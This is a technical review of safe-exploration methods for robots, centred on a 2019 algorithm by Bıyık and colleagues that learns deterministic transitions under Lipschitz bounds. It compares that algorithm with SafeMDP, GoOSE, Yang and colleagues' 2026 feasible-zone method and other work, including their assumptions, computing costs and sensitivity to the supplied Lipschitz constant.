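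Bıyık and colleagues note that Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate an unknown function and give a margin of error at every point, would be faster to compute. But Gaussian processes are also slow by current standards. According to Murali and colleagues, the computation needed to update one grows with the cube of the number of measurements, whereas their estimator takes the same time for every update. On the Martian map, their robot's exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 seconds for the Gaussian-process method.

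Extra dimensions are a bigger obstacle. The quadrotor's state, for example, is ten numbers. With only ten grid values for each, there would be ten billion states, too many for the robot to store a possible-outcome set for each state and action, let alone compare tests.

The number of moves also grows with the number of dimensions, so a faster computer would solve only part of the problem. The robot can infer little about places far from its tests, so it has to explore along the entire edge of the safe set. On a line, the edge is two points. With 100 grid points along each side, the edge of a square has 396 points and the surface of a cube has 58,808.

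More recent work on this kind of problem has also stayed in low dimensions. Yang and colleagues, who also use a Lipschitz bound to explore with unknown deterministic transitions, tested their algorithm on two tasks with two-dimensional states and one with three-dimensional states. The three-dimensional task, steering a unicycle around an obstacle, had 7,161 grid states and five actions. The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs, and they write that it "might be unacceptable" for high-dimensional systems or fine grids. They propose replacing the exact tables with neural networks, which would make larger problems manageable but add approximation errors that a deterministic guarantee would have to account for.

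## How the paper relates to other work on safe exploration

A robot in unfamiliar surroundings may not know where its actions will take it (its transitions) or which places are dangerous. Many methods give the robot one of these and have it learn the other. Bıyık and colleagues give it neither, so their robot has to learn its transitions, and it treats a place as dangerous until it can prove that it could return from it.

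### Methods that know the transitions

Bıyık, Margoliash, Alimo and Sadigh contrast their algorithm with SafeMDP, a 2016 method by Turchetta and colleagues for a robot that knows its transitions but has to measure how safe each state is. Suppose a rover must stay off slopes steeper than 25 degrees, and the slope changes by at most 5 degrees per metre. If the rover measures 10 degrees where it stands, all the ground within three metres must be safe. This Lipschitz argument resembles the one in the 2019 paper, but it concerns safety readings instead of landing points. Because SafeMDP estimates the readings with a Gaussian process, its guarantee holds only with high probability.

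Bıyık and colleagues object that known transitions and a "predefined safety function" can be restrictive assumptions in an unknown environment. The second complaint is a little unfair, because with SafeMDP, designers only choose what to measure, and the robot learns the values. Designers also benefit from being able to choose a measure that varies smoothly, whereas they can't choose a convenient transition function. For example, the distance to the nearest wall never changes by more than the distance the robot moves, even though a collision is sudden.

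A few months after the American Control Conference, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, described Bıyık and colleagues' setting as "discrete and deterministic MDPs with unknown dynamics and noiseless observations". They criticise methods that learn the whole safe region when the task needs only part of it. Their algorithm, GoOSE, takes suggestions from an ordinary algorithm that ignores safety. If a suggested destination is already proven safe, the robot goes there. Otherwise, GoOSE tests safe places that should help determine whether the destination is safe, and drops the destination if it would be unsafe even on the most favourable reading of the data.

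The complaint also applies to the 2019 algorithm, which aims to prove as many states safe as possible. A rover that has to work on a northern hill gains little from proving the southern plain safe. The possible-outcome sets could be used to make the search more selective. A state would count as possibly safe if some action there had at least one possible outcome in the safe set, and the robot could give up on destinations that failed this test. The test would not rule out every trap, though. Position 9 in Muddy Jumper is a trap, but the robot can never rule it out, because the possible outcomes of a jump of −12 from there include 7.8.

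Bıyık and Sadigh soon returned to the assumptions they had called restrictive. Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh (2020), in *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes*, study several robots, such as rovers on Mars, that know how their actions move them but not which states are safe. Each robot must also predict the others' moves, because two rovers on safe ground can still collide. The robots rely only on estimated probabilities of staying safe and being able to return. When no action meets all the limits, the algorithm takes the one with the lowest estimated risk of a joint accident. The 2019 algorithm does not allow such a risk, but it handles only one robot.

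### Methods that learn the transitions

The definition of safety as the ability to return comes from Moldovan and Abbeel. Their robot starts with a probability distribution over the ways its world might work. It may follow a plan only if, whenever someone recalls the robot, it would have at least a chosen probability of getting home. Deciding whether such a plan exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a cautious estimate of the chance of return, which keeps the robot safe but may exclude some good plans. They used this method to explore grids of up to 50 by 100 squares.

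Moldovan and Abbeel also argue that it is a mistake to label individual states as safe or unsafe, which is what the 2019 method does. Suppose an action has a small chance of trapping the robot. Taking it once may be acceptable, but a robot that repeats it forever will certainly get trapped, so neither label fits. This objection doesn't apply when transitions are deterministic and the robot accepts no risk, because repeating a safe action then can't make it unsafe.

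Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues had already combined unknown deterministic transitions with Lipschitz continuity in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), which the 2019 paper does not cite. Their robot starts with an approximate model of its own motion and a controller that keeps it stable in a small region. It learns the model's errors from noisy measurements. To prove that a larger region is safe, it uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the system comes to rest. In simulation, the algorithm improved the controller of an upright pendulum without letting it fall.

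Berkenkamp and colleagues need someone to supply the Lyapunov function, whereas the 2019 method in effect builds its own. If each state is numbered by the pass on which the robot proved it safe, the number falls with every step home. However, Berkenkamp and colleagues account for the states between grid points, a problem the 2019 paper does not resolve. They require the Lyapunov function to fall at each grid point by an extra margin large enough to cover all the points nearby.

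Of the work covered so far in this group, only Moldovan and Abbeel's has random transitions. Roderick and colleagues, who cite the 2019 paper as an example of the common assumption that a robot starts with a safe set, also study random transitions, which are unknown to their robot. The robot has a list of analogies instead of a Lipschitz constant. Their example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground. If a certain step moves the walker from position 5 to position 6 on the practice rope, the same step should do so on the high rope. A Lipschitz bound would be almost useless here if the state included height, because the two ropes are so far apart.

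However, analogies help little when two actions are only roughly similar. Roderick and colleagues measure the mismatch between two actions by comparing the probabilities of their matching outcomes. In a deterministic world, two actions would then match either perfectly or not at all, while a Lipschitz bound can still guarantee that the robot will land within 30 centimetres of a known point.

Their guarantee covers the whole run, however long it lasts. This matters because even a small risk at each step adds up over time. If every step had an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster, a robot would have only about a 5 per cent chance of surviving 300 steps.

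| Method | Supplied in advance | Learned by the robot | Safety guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) | Probabilities of different possible worlds | Transitions | Return with a chosen probability |
| Turchetta and colleagues (SafeMDP, 2016) | Transitions | Safety of each state | High probability |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) | Approximate model, stable controller, Lyapunov function | Errors in the model | High probability |
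| Bıyık and colleagues (2019) | Lipschitz constants, some transitions | Other transitions | Deterministic |
| Turchetta and colleagues (GoOSE, 2019) | Transitions, an algorithm that suggests destinations | Safety where the task needs it | High probability |
| Zhu and colleagues (2020) | Transition probabilities | Safety of each state, other robots' behaviour | Probabilistic limits |
| Roderick and colleagues (2021) | Rewards, analogies | Transition probabilities | High probability for the whole run |
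| Yang and colleagues (2026) | Constraints, Lipschitz constant, rough model | Transitions | Deterministic |

### The closest later method

Yang and colleagues published their method in February 2026. Like the 2019 algorithm, it keeps a set of possible outcomes for every state-action pair and uses a Lipschitz constant to shrink these sets. Their 28 references include SafeMDP and the 2017 work on stability but not the 2019 paper, so they may well have developed the shared ideas independently.

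The two methods define safety differently. Yang and colleagues give the robot a known constraint, such as "stay out of this rectangle", and look for a feasible zone, which is a set of state-action pairs that satisfy the constraint and whose possible outcomes all allow the robot to continue inside the zone. The robot doesn't need to be able to return home, so a docking platform it can't leave would be acceptable if it can stay there without breaking the constraint.

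The 2019 method never assumes that a state is safe in order to prove that it is. In a feasible zone, the safety proofs for new states may depend on one another, since a robot that circles among those states forever is safe. A robot stuck in mud is also safe by this standard unless the constraint rules that out, so the designers would need to know where the deep mud was. The 2019 robot can avoid deep mud that nobody has marked.

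Yang and colleagues also ask how much a robot could infer from its data. The outcomes still possible for every state-action pair form a graph, in which a line joins two outcomes if both could be true under the Lipschitz constant. A complete guess at the transition function picks one outcome for each state-action pair, and these outcomes must all be joined to one another, forming what graph theorists call a clique. An outcome that belongs to no such clique can't be real, and removing all of these outcomes gives what they call the least uncertain model.

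Finding the cliques is the NP-hard part. An outcome of one action may be compatible with some outcome of a second action and some outcome of a third, while those two aren't compatible with each other, so checking outcomes two at a time isn't enough. Yang and colleagues use this simpler check anyway, removing an outcome if some other state-action pair has no remaining outcome compatible with it, and repeating this until nothing changes.

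Even the simpler check uses more information than the 2019 rule, which compares an outcome only with recorded transitions. But the difference wouldn't have mattered in the 2019 simulations, because when positions lie on a continuous line, any outcome compatible with all the recorded ones also fits, together with them, a Lipschitz function defined everywhere, by a standard theorem.

The full algorithm alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and collecting data throughout that zone to reduce the model's uncertainty as far as possible. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the uncertainty never grows. In a finite world, the process must end at an equilibrium, where the zone is already the largest feasible one under the model and more data from it would not improve the model.

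They present this equilibrium as the proper goal of safe exploration. It usefully defines when a robot has finished, but the zone at equilibrium may be much smaller than the truly safe one. The robot found 52 per cent of the feasible zone in their pendulum test and 96 per cent in their unicycle test. They can't tell whether the shortfall on the pendulum comes from the limits of safe exploration or from their simplified check.

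The proof also leaves out travel between tests, because Yang and colleagues assume that the robot can start a trial from any state. In each round, it tests every state-action pair in the zone. Their double integrator, a simple model of an object whose speed changes when the robot pushes it, has 1,271 states and five actions. The algorithm needed only eight rounds, but each could involve up to 6,355 tests. A rover on Mars might spend most of its time travelling between tests, and the 2019 algorithm divides its score by the number of steps to account for this.

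### How strong is the smoothness assumption?

Berkenkamp and colleagues call Lipschitz continuity typical in control theory, which fits the 2019 paper's "mild" better than the "strong" of Roderick and colleagues. Both words can be right, because it is one thing for a Lipschitz constant to exist and another for the designers to know a value small enough to be useful. The double integrator shows how much the second point matters. Its true constant is 1.73, and Yang and colleagues tried several larger values:

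| Constant supplied | Rounds before exploration stopped | Share of the feasible zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Overestimating the constant by 10 per cent added two rounds, and overestimating it by 16 per cent stopped almost all exploration. The grid probably explains part of this sudden drop. States in the test are pairs of whole numbers, so knowing an action's outcome at one grid point leaves nine possible outcomes at the next if the constant is 1.73 or 1.90, but thirteen if it is 2.00. A finer grid might give a more gradual decline.

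There was a similar threshold for how much the robot had to know at the start. When Yang and colleagues gave it the exact outcomes of 15 state-action pairs near the centre, it found 0.44 per cent of the zone, but with 39 pairs it found the whole zone.

When a constant is unknown, they advise starting with an overestimate and lowering it until exploration makes reasonable progress, without going below the true value. But designers who don't know the true value can't tell when they have gone below it.

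Other methods need comparable knowledge in a different form. Those based on Gaussian processes usually need a bound on how complicated the unknown function is, and the method of Roderick and colleagues needs someone to supply valid analogies. Another option is to keep sudden events out of the transition function. In the unicycle test, the obstacle appears only in the constraint, as a rectangle the robot must stay out of, so the robot's motion stays smooth. This would avoid the problem with walls described earlier, as long as the designers know where the walls are.

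### What became of the authors' plans

In 2019 Bıyık and colleagues were planning experiments on real robots and an extension to stochastic environments, where the same action can have different results. They also wanted the robot to plan through several uncertain actions in a row and to apply what it had learned in simulation to the real world.

They do not seem to have followed most of this up. Lira Lab's *Publications*, which lists the work of Bıyık and his research group up to November 2026, includes only one later title plainly about safe exploration, the 2020 paper on several robots. None of the titles refers to a real-robot or stochastic version of the 2019 algorithm. However, the papers may cover work that their titles don't mention, and Margoliash or Alimo may have continued the work separately.

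*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), from another group, describes a similar extension in which a robot plans through several uncertain actions at once. Every plan has to be safe under all the transition functions that the robot still considers possible, and lead somewhere informative under at least one of them. If the robot ends up somewhere else, it can still learn about its dynamics from the difference between the prediction and the result. It must always be able to return to a known safe set, but it doesn't have to go back or be reset between tests. The method also allows for bounded noise, and its guarantee holds with high probability. It was tested on simulated racing cars and drones.

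In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) extend GoOSE to random transitions, such as those of a rover that may skid. They tested their method on a real robot arm that had to handle unfamiliar objects safely. But the method is given the probability of each action's outcomes in advance and has to learn only which states are safe, so this experiment doesn't show how the 2019 approach would work on real hardware.
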